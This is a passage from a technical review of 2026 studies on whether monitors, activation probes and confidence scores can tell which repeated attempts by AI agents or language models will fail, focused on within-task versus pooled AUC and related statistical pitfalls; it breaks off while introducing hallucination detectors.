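
### Mistakes that change the result

Step 3 restricts the conclusion to mixed units, which made up between 22% and 41% of units in the five collections studied by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues. A unit with success probability q and r attempts is mixed with probability 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. For a task that the agent solves 90% of the time, this probability is 27% with three attempts and 65% with ten. For a task that it solves 99% of the time, it is about 10% with ten attempts. A within-unit AUC therefore provides little evidence about the rare failures of a dependable agent, which may be the ones its operator most wants to catch.

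Sometimes there are no mixed units. Mozaffari and Nadi (2026), in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, classify recordings of people's eye movements. In five of their 13 classification problems, each person's recordings all had the same label, so within-person AUC was undefined. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, could not compute even a pooled AUC for one model's answers to questions about long documents, because every labelled answer was a hallucination.

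#### Leave-one-out failure rates

In the Django example, leaving the current run out of its task's failure rate turned every same-task tie into an error. The same happens in any mixed unit. If P of its n runs failed, each failed run scores (P − 1)/(n − 1) and each successful run scores P/(n − 1), which is higher, so the within-unit AUC is exactly 0. Bulut points out that this is purely mechanical and that the neutral value is still 0.5. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the current run only for the pooled AUC. For the within-unit AUC, they give all runs of a unit the same failure rate.

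The effect is harder to notice when the leave-one-out rate is one input among several. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also built a predictor that combines this rate with features of the current run, but they report no within-unit AUC for it because including the rate makes that AUC impossible to identify. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this problem by computing a task's success rate from half of its attempts and scoring only the other half. All scored attempts at the task then have the same rate, so any discrimination between them has to come from the runs.

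A milder form of the same effect occurs when an analyst splits a task's runs between folds. Holding out a failed run leaves one fewer failure for that task in the training data. A predictor that memorizes how often each task fails then tends to give failed runs slightly lower scores than successful ones. This can raise the pooled AUC while lowering the within-unit AUC.

#### Scores from different folds

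Each fold's scores come from a separately trained model, and a score of 0.4 from one model may mean the same as 0.5 from another. Mozaffari and Nadi explain that this can bias an AUC computed over all folds together, usually downwards if the predictor has little or no signal. One reason is that a fold with many failures leaves few for training, so the model that scores this fold predicts a low failure rate. Their remedy is to count only pairs whose two scores come from the same fold, and to give each fold a similar mix of outcomes.

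The within-unit AUC doesn't have this problem if all runs of a unit are in one fold, because the same model then scores both runs in every pair. The pooled AUC still has it, so a reported gap between the two may be too small. Pawar and colleagues average the AUCs of their five folds in the main tables, but combine the scores from all folds when they compare models and compute intervals. Training the same predictor several times from different random starting points requires similar care. Srinivasan and colleagues trained one monitor three times and averaged the three AUCs instead of combining the scores.

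#### Checkpoints that reveal how a run ends

A monitor that reads part of a run has to do so at a point that can be identified while the run is in progress. If an evaluation instead shows it the first quarter of each run, the number of visible turns reveals the run's final length, since a run with 20 visible turns must last 80. Nobody knows the final length during the run, and it is often related to failure.

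Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this leak with Automata, a published monitor that represents an agent's run as movement between a few states. Its AUC was 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn that covered a similar amount of each run. Predicting from final length alone gave an AUC of 0.614.

Checkpoints at fixed turns or token counts remove the leak, but runs that end early drop out of the later ones. The 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models included 926 mixed units at turn 2 and 620 at turn 20. If the AUC differs between these turns, it may be because different runs remain. Srinivasan and colleagues report the share of runs still active at each checkpoint, which was 23% at 60,000 tokens in their main collection. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues follow the same 63,657 runs, all with at least ten turns, across the early checkpoints. This makes the checkpoints comparable,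 but a live monitor couldn't select those runs at turn 1, because their length isn't known yet.

### Intervals and tests

Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) argue in *Beyond Point Estimates* that researchers typically report prediction metrics as single numbers with no measure of uncertainty, and that dependence in the data makes this problem worse. Repeated runs of one unit are dependent in this way.

Resampling by unit takes this into account. With 200 mixed units, the analyst draws 200 units at random with replacement, includes all of a unit's runs each time it is drawn, and recomputes the within-unit AUC. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% interval. What to resample depends on the claim. Srinivasan and colleagues resample tasks for the within-task AUC and whole repositories for the pooled AUC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues resample models when they ask whether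 stronger models are harder to predict.

Resampling stored scores leaves out the variation from retraining the predictor. Mozaffari and Nadi retrain their classifier on every resample, but their 95% intervals were too wide, containing the true value 99.7% of the time in simulations.

To test whether a within-unit AUC differs from 0.5, the analyst can shuffle the outcomes within each unit and recompute the AUC many times. If the scores contain no information about which run of a unit will fail, the real AUC should look like a typical shuffled one. Shuffling across the whole data set would be wrong because it would change the number of failures and successes in each unit, and the spread of the within-unit AUC under chance depends on those numbers.

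A monitor is also more likely to pass such a test by chance if researchers try it at many checkpoints. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a p-value of 0.027 at one checkpoint in the collection with 17 models, but the result was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

Shuffling outcomes can also expose faults in the analysis. Srinivasan and colleagues checked their method by shuffling outcomes within tasks, which should give an AUC of about 0.50. It did not in one of their four combinations of model and agent framework, so they did not claim that the real AUC for that combination was close to chance.

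A non-significant result does not show that an AUC is close to 0.5, because the study may have been too small. In an *equivalence test*, the analyst chooses a range around 0.5 within which an AUC would be too weak to matter. The analyst then tests whether the AUC is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed if the 90% interval lies inside the range. Srinivasan and colleagues used the ranges 0.45 to 0.55 and 0.47 to 0.53. For a predictor they trained only on comparisons within tasks, 38,447 pairs from 1,737 mixed tasks gave a 90% interval of 0.49 to 0.51, which is inside both ranges.

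Bulut, by contrast, set no such range before testing whether the early part of a solution improves on a predictor that has only the question. The gain in AUC was 0.026, with an interval from −0.054 to 0.167. Bulut correctly describes this as a failure to detect a gain, because the interval includes gains as large as 0.167, which would be substantial.

### How many units are enough?

We can work out the precision of a within-unit AUC before training any predictor, from the numbers of failures and successes alone. Take one unit with P failures and N successes, and suppose the scores are random and without ties. The number of pairs in which the failed run scores higher then has mean PN/2 and variance PN(P + N + 1)/12, a standard result for the Mann–Whitney test. If the units are independent, their variances add up. Dividing the square root of the sum by the total number of pairs gives the standard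 deviation of the pair-weighted AUC under chance, which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report with their tests:

SD = √(Σ PN(P + N + 1)/12) ÷ Σ PN

The sums run over the mixed units. For one unit with five failures and five successes, the variance is 25 × 11/12 = 22.9, so the SD of the within-unit AUC is √22.9/25, or 0.19. For a hundred such units, the SD is √2,292/2,500, or 0.019.

The smallest AUC that a study can reliably detect is 0.5 plus 2.80 times this SD. The multiplier is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection. With a hundred units of five failures and five successes each, the smallest detectable AUC is about 0.554.

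Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also get 0.554 for one of their collections, but with a different method. They resampled 142 mixed units of at most ten runs each and got a standard error of 0.0193. They conclude that their data rule out an AUC of about 0.554 or higher for early signals in the model's activations, but not an AUC of 0.53.

Lopsided units are much less informative. With one failure and nine successes, the SD for a single unit is 0.32, and it takes 278 such units to match the precision of a hundred balanced ones. Units whose runs all failed or all succeeded contribute nothing. In the collection with 17 models, this leaves about 1,500 of the 6,834 runs, in 500 mixed units with two pairs each. The formula gives an SD of 0.018 for this collection.

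The formula treats every unit as equally unpredictable. This is right for testing against chance, but it understates the standard error of an average meant to cover future units. If the true AUCs vary between units as much as the c-index did between the CRASH centres (τ = 0.085), 100 units with five failures and five successes each give a standard error of about 0.021. Ten units with 50 failures and 50 successes each give about 0.033 from the same total number of runs. For estimating performance on future units, adding units is therefore better than adding runs of the same ones.

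### Judging a single deployment

A customer of an AI agent usually has only one deployment to judge. If it has produced five failures and five successes, random scores will reach an AUC of 0.80 or higher about once in 13 times. To be significant at the 5% level, the failure must score higher than the success in at least 23 of the 25 possible pairs of one failure and one success. An AUC of 0.5 would also be weak evidence, since a useful predictor could score that low by bad luck.

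More runs help, but when failures are rare, precision is limited mainly by the number of failures. If the agent fails 5% of the time, the formula implies that detecting a within-deployment AUC of 0.70 takes about 345 runs, including 17 failures. An AUC of 0.60 takes about 1,375 runs with 69 failures, and an AUC of 0.554 takes nearly 4,800 runs with about 240 failures. A model update while the runs are being collected can make the earlier ones a poor guide to the current system.

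These numbers are for comparisons between any two runs in the deployment, which will mostly be runs of different tasks, so a run-blind predictor could do well by recognizing the harder tasks. Testing whether a predictor can tell apart attempts at the same task requires repeated attempts. Few tasks recur in identical form in ordinary use, so the operator would have to rerun some on purpose.

A narrow interval around a benchmark result describes the average AUC over many units. For a single customer, the prediction interval is more relevant. A vendor with many deployments could estimate one, but comparing the deployments' raw AUCs would be misleading. If each deployment had five failures and five successes and τ were 0.085, only about 16% of the variance between the observed AUCs would reflect real differences. If the average AUC were 0.60, the best estimate for a deployment with an observed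 AUC of 0.90 would then be about 0.65.

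## Can early signs in an agent's run tell which attempts will fail?

Signs in the first part of a run mostly don't show which attempts will fail. Two preprints from October 2026 compared failed and successful attempts at the same task, and both found early signs nearly useless for telling them apart. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied coding agents and general assistants, while Srinivasan and colleagues studied only coding agents. Both also found a signal later in some runs, so whether failure can be predicted depends partly on how long a monitor can wait.

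### Scoring the first few turns

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used public collections of runs in which agents had attempted the same tasks repeatedly.

| Collection | Agent framework | Model | Runs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | SWE-agent | three Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 |
| SWE-rebench | OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 |
| LiveClawBench | OpenClaw | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 |
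| Latent Programming Horizons | not specified | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | not specified | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 |

LiveClawBench has assistant tasks from ten domains, and the other collections have software issues from real code repositories. The Latent Programming Horizons data include the exact tokens the model processed, so the researchers could replay the runs and record the model's internal activations.

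Their basic predictor uses only the first few turns of a run. Its features are things like the length of the messages and tool outputs, the number of error words, how often the agent repeats itself, how many tools it has used and which words appear. The researchers fed these features to logistic regression and to gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They always tested on tasks that were absent from the training data. For the Llama runs, the results were:

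| Turns used | Runs included | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| none (difficulty oracle) | 80,036 | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The *difficulty oracle* in the last row is the run-blind predictor from earlier, which uses only failure rates. Its pooled AUC is 0.26 higher than the five-turn predictor's.

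The within-task AUC of 0.653 after 20 turns is a real signal, but by then 56% of the runs are already over.

On the OpenHands runs, the same approach did no better than chance within tasks. The within-task AUC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20, and every interval included 0.5. The pooled AUC was between 0.660 and 0.672, so by that measure the monitor looked about as good as it had on the Llama runs. The difference between the collections does not seem to come from the choice of features, because repeating the Llama analysis with only the eight features used for the OpenHands runs changed the results by at most 0.035.

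On the LiveClawBench runs, the within-task AUC was 0.498 to 0.542 and the pooled AUC was 0.732 to 0.752. The researchers also tested how much the current run adds to a prediction when the outcomes of other attempts at the same task are known. The failure rate of the other attempts alone had a pooled AUC of 0.894. Adding features from the whole current run, including its end, raised this to 0.923, but the average squared error of the predicted probabilities stayed at 0.103. Without the other attempts, features of the complete run had a within-task AUC of only 0.587.

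The paper reports that none of its shuffling tests rejected a within-task AUC of 0.5 after correction for multiple testing. This can hardly apply to the Llama runs after five turns. If no unit in that collection had more than 100 runs, the formula in the previous section gives a standard deviation under chance of about 0.006 at most, and the AUC of 0.543 exceeds 0.5 by about seven times that amount. The paper also describes this collection as remaining above chance under other weightings, so the statement presumably refers to the other two collections.

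### The Automata monitor

Simple features might miss signs that a better monitor would use, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested monitors from other groups. One was Automata, which Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automata from Agent Traces*. They built it from the order of an agent's activities. Their program labels each message with an activity, such as searching, editing or running code, treats the latest activity as the agent's current state, and counts how often runs move from one state to another. For SWE-agent, this gives 25 states.

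The method then computes features of a new run for each state, such as how often the agent visited it and how many errors occurred there, along with features that measure how unusual the agent's moves were. A gradient-boosting classifier turns these into a failure score. On complete runs, the pooled AUC was 0.941 for the telecom tasks of τ²-bench and 0.799 for SWE-agent.

Some of this success depends on having the complete run. In a simpler linear model for SWE-agent, the feature with the largest weight was whether the agent got as far as submitting a solution, which is not yet known at turn five.

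The telecom figure may also reflect task difficulty. The data contain runs by four models on the same tasks, and Cho and colleagues describe splitting the runs randomly into training and test sets. The same task could therefore appear in both, and the classifier could learn which tasks usually fail. They also checked that the score isn't just a measure of run length. On SWE-agent, the structural features had an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.659 for length. But this comparison doesn't show whether the features help to identify the task.

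Cho and colleagues also tried a simple monitor for use during a run, with two rules based on how often the agent goes round in cycles and how many different states it has visited. On SWE-agent it flagged 95.5% of the failing runs, on average 32% of the way through, and 85.9% of its flags were correct. But 84.3% of all the runs failed, so flagging every run would have been correct nearly as often. Flagging every run would also have had a slightly higher F1 score (0.914 against 0.904), which combines the share of failures flagged with the share of flags that are correct. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this and instead report an AUC of 0.66 at the 25% checkpoint, but such a checkpoint reveals the run's final length, as the previous section explained.

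The original code was unavailable, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt Automata from its description. On complete SWE-agent runs, their version had a pooled AUC of 0.806, close to the published 0.799. After one turn, it had a pooled AUC of 0.565 and a within-task AUC of 0.507. This is a harsh test, because Automata counts moves between activities and a run has hardly any after one turn. Still, the drop shows that the published AUC does not measure how early the monitor becomes useful.

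### The EarlyEval monitor

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had a different purpose, to reduce the cost of testing agents. It ends a run once the result is predictable and records the predicted result. Testing a frontier model once on SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and a team may repeat the test dozens of times while developing an agent.

EarlyEval uses two classifiers, one to predict success and one to predict failure, and applies both at every step. The run ends when either reaches a preset confidence. The classifiers train on other agents' runs on the same benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, it ended about 35% of runs early, predicted the outcome of 95% of these correctly and saved 26% of all steps. Stopping early changed the measured success rates of the 16 agents by 1.1 percentage points on average.

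For this purpose, ending a run because nearly every agent fails the task is reasonable. EarlyEval does not need to predict which of several attempts by the same agent will fail, and its accuracy figures don't show whether it can.

Some evidence suggests that the classifiers use more than the task's difficulty. When Shi and colleagues removed all features of the agent's behaviour, the share of steps saved fell from 26% to 16% at about the same accuracy. Removing the task description made almost no difference. But the agent's commands and the replies to them also reveal the task, so removing the description does not hide it from the classifiers.

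Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested EarlyEval's released features on the OpenHands runs. Before the agent acted, the pooled AUC was as high as 0.72, while the within-task AUC was necessarily 0.5. After one step, the within-task AUC was between 0.49 and 0.52 in 14 variants of the monitor. It was still below 0.58 at the end of the run, when the pooled AUC had reached 0.77. On the Llama runs, the within-task AUC was slightly higher, at 0.50 to 0.57 after five steps.

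This test was harder than EarlyEval's intended use because the tasks were new to it. Normally it can learn what a successful run of a task looks like from other agents' attempts, which could raise its within-task AUC. A fairer test could use existing data from Shi and colleagues, who collected three runs per task from each of 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tool-use tasks. These runs would allow comparisons between attempts by the same model.

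A third monitor, released by Dubey, did no better early on. On the OpenHands runs, its pooled AUC was between 0.44 and 0.55 for the first 30 steps. Its within-task AUC later reached 0.55 to 0.57.

The Automata and EarlyEval papers came out in August and September 2026, before either October study, so they contain no reply to these tests.

### Probes of the model's activations

A model's activations might contain information about the outcome that does not show in the agent's actions. To look for it, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed the runs of Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B up to turn 1, 3, 5 or 10. They recorded the activations at four layers for the last token the model had produced, and trained a linear classifier on these activations to predict the outcome.

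The average within-task AUC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one combination of turn and layer was significant after correction for multiple tests, a Qwen probe with an AUC of 0.551. The method itself worked, since the classifier reached an AUC of 1.000 when the researchers gave it a feature that encoded the outcome and stayed near 0.5 when they gave it random noise. The activations also contained other information, which probes could use to identify the code repository almost perfectly and recover the length of the transcript.

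Length alone was a better predictor than the best probe in the pooled data. For Laguna, the researchers built a baseline from the position in tokens, its logarithm and the number of turns so far. Its pooled AUC was higher than the best probe's by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. Yet its within-task AUC was only 0.502 to 0.503. After one turn, a transcript's length probably depends mostly on how long the issue description is and what the agent opened first, so it reflects the task more than the attempt.

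These results seem to conflict with those of Ruan and colleagues, whose probes predicted failure from the first rounds of a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that such probes may be detecting difficult tasks. That is plausible, but they tested their own probes on coding tasks, whereas Ruan and colleagues used a crafting game and a simulated online shop.

The negative result is also limited in scope. To save memory, the researchers left out Laguna runs of more than 16,000 tokens, which reduced the mixed units from 203 to 142. They used only linear probes and only one token per checkpoint. There may still be a weak signal for Laguna, as discussed in the previous section.

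### 20,000 tokens into a run

Srinivasan and colleagues had more data on coding agents, with 147,002 runs across four combinations of model and framework. The first combination is OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder, which accounts for the 67,074 runs described above. The other three come from a collection released by NVIDIA: SWE-agent with Qwen3.5-122B, OpenHands with Qwen3.5-122B, and OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5.

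The main checkpoint was at 20,000 tokens, when nearly all runs were still active. By then, 88% of the Qwen3-Coder runs had executed a test and 33% had made an edit.

The simplest predictor was a logistic regression on features of the issue description and on counts, such as the number of files inspected, commands repeated and errors received. For the Qwen3-Coder runs, adding the counts to the issue features raised the pooled AUC from 0.57 to 0.61. The within-task AUC was 0.49 to 0.50 in all four combinations. The AUC was 0.56 for pairs of runs on different issues in the same repository, compared with 0.49 for pairs on the same issue, so the slight pooled gain did not come only from recognizing difficult repositories.

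A model trained on all runs together learns partly from differences between tasks, which might drown out weaker differences between attempts. The researchers therefore also trained a *task-conditional* model, which learns only by comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task. This did not help either:

| Framework and model | Within-task AUC at 20,000 tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
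| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 0.50 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.51 | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 0.48 | 0.45 to 0.52 |

For the three OpenHands combinations, the equivalence tests placed the AUC between 0.47 and 0.53. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, because it limits how good these particular predictors could be. The researchers made no such claim for SWE-agent, where their check with shuffled outcomes had failed.

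They also fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to read the issue and the most recent part of the transcript. Each training step paired a successful attempt with a failed one at the same task. On 16,818 such pairs from 859 mixed tasks, the within-task AUC was 0.50 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51). The equivalence test placed the AUC between 0.45 and 0.55.

This result is weaker evidence about language models as monitors than it might seem. Always predicting a 50% chance of success gives a log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, of 0.693. The fine-tuned model's log loss was between 0.879 and 1.788 on the three test folds, so it was often confidently wrong, which is consistent with overfitting. It had fewer than 600 mixed tasks to train on in each fold, and it could process only 4,096 tokens at a time, about a fifth of the transcript. A larger model with more training data and the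 whole transcript might do better.

On tasks with a success rate above 75%, the within-task AUC was close to chance, at 0.496 for the counts and 0.503 for the language model. These results don't support the idea that early mistakes might be easier to spot on tasks the agent usually solves, where a failure could be the result of an avoidable wrong turn.

### Waiting longer

In the Qwen3-Coder runs, a weak signal appeared after 20,000 tokens. The within-task AUC of the count model was 0.52 at 30,000 tokens, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000. Over the same span, the share of runs still active fell from 93% to 69% and then 23%, so the AUC may have risen partly because the mix of remaining runs changed. In the other three combinations, the AUC was still indistinguishable from chance at 40,000 tokens.

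The Llama runs provide better evidence that waiting itself improves prediction. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed the same 63,657 runs from turn 1 to turn 10, and the within-task AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The further rise to 0.65 at turn 20 could again be partly due to a change in which runs remained. Training directly on within-task comparisons helped little in the early turns, with AUCs of 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five.

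In the runs used for the activation probes, features of the agent's behaviour also predicted failure at near-chance levels in the early turns, and their within-task AUC was 0.656 once the run was complete. FailFast-RestartSmart, a monitor with reported token savings on SWE-bench Verified, raises no alarms during the first 20 steps, which is consistent with this pattern.

The two October studies differ slightly in their findings on the 67,074 runs they share. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found no signal up to turn 20 and connect this with the strength of the model. But Srinivasan and colleagues found a signal in the same runs from 30,000 tokens onwards, so the model's strength is not the whole explanation, and turn 20 may have been too early.

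Even a finished run can be hard to judge, even with the reference solution. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that made the correct one-line fix at step 23 of 45, after which anyone with the reference solution could tell that it would succeed. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested a related idea on finished runs, measuring how many of the sections changed in the reference solution overlapped with the agent's edits. This measure separated successful runs from failed ones with a within-task AUC of only 0.62. An agent can edit the right lines and still get the fix wrong, or it can fix the bug somewhere else.

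### Weaker and stronger models

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues computed a separate within-task AUC for each of the 17 models on LiveClawBench. The weakest model had an AUC of 0.832, the clearest within-task result in either study, while the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. Across all 17, more capable models tended to have lower within-task AUCs (correlation −0.66, p = 0.004). The same pattern appeared between models of one family and in the Llama runs, where the AUC after ten turns was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

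The AUCs for individual models in LiveClawBench are imprecise because the collection has only 1,000 same-unit pairs, or about 59 per model. For a model with an average number of mixed tasks, the AUC would have a standard deviation of about 0.075 under chance, so the AUCs of the two strongest models are consistent with either no signal (0.5) or a modest one. The weakest model's AUC of 0.832 is unlikely to be due to chance, unless that model had far fewer mixed tasks than average.

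The correlation does not establish that greater capability makes failures harder to predict, and the researchers don't claim that it does. A weak model may fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work, while a strong one may produce a sensible-looking solution with a subtle error. But the models also differ in which tasks are mixed, meaning that they sometimes solve them and sometimes fail. A strong model probably always solves the tasks that are mixed for a weak model, and the weak model probably never solves those that are mixed for the strong one. The AUCs would then come from different tasks, which could explain why they differ. Comparing two models only on tasks that are mixed for both would help separate these explanations.

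### How much weight can the near-chance results bear?

The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence because they are not independent. Both come from North Carolina State University, and they share an author, Wesley Assunção, and the same 67,074 OpenHands runs. The Llama, LiveClawBench and activation results in one study and the three NVIDIA combinations in the other come from separate data. Wrong outcome labels could also push an AUC towards 0.5. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by deliberately corrupting labels, and concluded that the actual error rate was too low to hide an AUC of around 0.60.

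A near-chance AUC has two possible explanations. The outcome may still depend on what the agent happens to do after 20,000 tokens, so no monitor could predict it well at that point. Alternatively, the attempt may already be on a bad path that these monitors fail to recognize, in which case a better monitor could help. Recorded runs cannot show which explanation is right, because each one continues in only one way. An experimenter could test this by copying the agent's state at 20,000 tokens in each attempt and letting it continue many times. If the continuations of some attempts at a task succeeded far more often than those of others, the attempts would already differ at 20,000 tokens in a way that a monitor could try to detect.

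Neither study had a large language model judge the unfinished transcript, though one might detect, for example, that the agent has misunderstood the bug. Liang and colleagues used such judges, but they had only one run per task, so they could not test whether the judges can tell which attempts at the same task will fail.

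## Can confidence scores and probes tell which answers to the same question are wrong?

Some confidence scores and probes can identify which answers to the same question are wrong, mainly those that use the finished answer. Scores from the first few words of a long solution are nearly useless for this, and average token probabilities help a little with some models. Classifiers that use a model's activations over a whole short answer do much better.

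Answers are easier to study than agent runs because repeating a question takes little compute. The coding-agent collections had about ten attempts per task, while some of the collections below have hundreds of answers per question. Researchers sample many answers to one question, mark each as right or wrong, give each a score, and compare the scores of the right and wrong answers.

A score can come from the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) as it writes, or the model can state how confident it is. Researchers can also train a probe on the model's activations, or ask it the question several times and measure how much its answers agree.

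### A probe after four tokens

Several papers report that probes can predict whether a model's reasoning will end in a correct answer, sometimes within the first few tokens, with pooled AUCs between 0.79 and 0.95. Bulut suspected that such probes mostly detect difficult problems. On the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, predicting whether an attempt is correct from the pass rate of the problem's other attempts gave an AUC of 0.873, which is within the range reported for probes.

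For a direct test, Bulut rebuilt a probe by Joey David, who had reported an AUC of 0.84 after four tokens using one solution per problem. Bulut used a public collection of 128 mathematics problems, each with 256 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The collection doesn't include the model's activations, so Bulut recovered them by running the recorded text through a compressed copy of the model.

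The rebuilt probe had a pooled AUC of 0.849 after four tokens, close to David's figure. Bulut calculated the within-problem AUC on the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect solutions. These problems contained 94% of all failures.

| Tokens written so far | Pooled AUC | Within-problem AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
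| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The within-problem AUC was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points that Bulut tested. After four tokens, its 95% interval was 0.466 to 0.527.

The pooled AUC falls as the solution gets longer, but it should rise if the probe detected how well the solution was going. Bulut attributes the fall to the activations losing information about the problem as the model writes; they still contain some just after the prompt. Even at its best, the probe captured only part of that information. On the same solutions, the pass rate of the problem's other 255 attempts had a pooled AUC of 0.981.

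After seeing the main results, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations before training, to check whether differences between problems had hidden weaker differences between solutions. The within-problem AUC was then 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32 (95% interval 0.522 to 0.588) and 0.52 to 0.54 after that. So there is a weak signal from about 32 tokens onwards.

Bulut also trained a separate probe for each problem. For three of the 22 problems, the probes had AUCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78 after four tokens. When Bulut shuffled the outcomes, the highest AUC for any problem was between 0.53 and 0.76, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the top two. In those two problems, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. The model had apparently answered without reasoning when it failed, and the probes could detect this from the first tokens.

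These three problems contain 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they get 4% of the weight in an average weighted by failures, compared with 14% if all problems were weighted equally. An average can be near 0.5 even when failures are easy to spot on a few questions. All three problems had low failure rates, and on some problems where most solutions failed, the probes could not distinguish failures from successes. For coding agents, by contrast, Srinivasan and colleagues found no early signal on tasks with success rates above 75%.

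A separate probe for each problem would have little practical use, because it needs many marked solutions to that problem. The probe trained with averages subtracted doesn't need them. It did equally well on the two problems with short failures, which it had not trained on, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.86. On the third problem its AUC was 0.33, so it tended to rank the solutions in the wrong order.

### Adding early signals to a question-only baseline

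Following a plan fixed in advance, Bulut also ran a test that needs only one attempt per problem. It compares a predictor given only the question with one also given the start of the attempt. The data came from 89 mathematics problems and two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B.

The baseline used the problem's official difficulty level and topic, simple counts such as the number of equations in its text, and the model's name. The other predictor added fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens, including how uncertain the model was about each token and how much its activations changed. On held-out problems, adding these measurements raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.85. For a second outcome, whether fresh attempts of up to 4,096 tokens usually solved the problem, adding them lowered the AUC from 0.88 to 0.78.

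Neither change was statistically significant, but with only 33 runs on 17 problems, the interval for the first was too wide to rule out a large gain. For Gemma, the baseline already ranked all 16 test runs perfectly, so early signals could not improve its ranking. The within-problem results are much stronger evidence.

### Token probabilities

Zhou and colleagues tested scores based on token probabilities with five models, using two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. They collected 512 answers per question from each model, for a total of 660,480.

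One of their two best scores was the *logit gap*. At each position, it is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the most likely token's probability to the twentieth most likely token's. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.0001, the gap is ln(9,000), or about 9.1. A large gap means the model gave its top choice a much higher probability than the lower-ranked alternatives. An answer's score is the average gap over all its tokens, and higher scores should indicate a correct answer.

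Averaged over models and question sets, the correct answer had the larger gap in 80.1% of pairs from different questions, but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. Pairs from different questions made up 99.05% of the total, so the pooled AUC was 0.799. The averages for each model were:

| Model | Same-question pairs | Different-question pairs | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
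| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |

The logit gap therefore carries some information about individual answers from the two Qwen models and the smaller Gemma. For Gemma 4-26B, the conclusion depends on how the questions are weighted, because giving every question equal weight raises its within-question AUC from 0.498 to 0.568. The same change raises the average over all models from 0.583 to 0.615.

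A simpler score, the average log-probability of the most likely token, did worse, with a pooled AUC of 0.697 but a within-question AUC of 0.507. For Gemma 4-26B, the within-question AUC was 0.416, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence scores than correct answers to the same question.

The contrast between questions and answers arises partly because the two comparisons cover different sets of questions. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong enter only the different-question pairs. Zhou and colleagues checked this with a *C-index*, the share of question pairs in which the question with the higher success rate also has the higher average score. For the logit gap, the C-index was 0.740 on all questions and 0.666 on questions with both right and wrong answers. The within-question AUC, with questions weighted equally, was 0.615, and the difference of 0.05 between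 it and the C-index on these mixed questions was no longer statistically significant.

In all five models, average certainty was also higher for numbers, punctuation and mathematical symbols than for ordinary words. An answer with more formulas can therefore score higher than another answer to the same question without being more likely to be right. Giving all four types equal weight changed the within-question AUC only slightly, for example from 0.674 to 0.684 for Qwen3-8B.

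The position of the tokens mattered more. The logit gap over the first tokens helped to identify questions a model would often get wrong, but it was close to chance for comparing answers to the same question. The last part of a response was more informative about the individual answer, and using only the tokens of the final answer gave an average within-question AUC of 0.633. This agrees with Bulut's results for early probes, although the scores and models differ.

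### Detectors that use the whole answer

In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) got much higher within-question AUCs. They compared three *hallucination detectors*, classifiers trained to recognize false answers from a model's activations. HARP scores each token using the model's last layer. ACT-ViT applies a neural network designed for images to many layers and tokens together. LOTUS, the researchers' own method, summarizes the activations in nine middle layers by their highest and lowest values over the answer.

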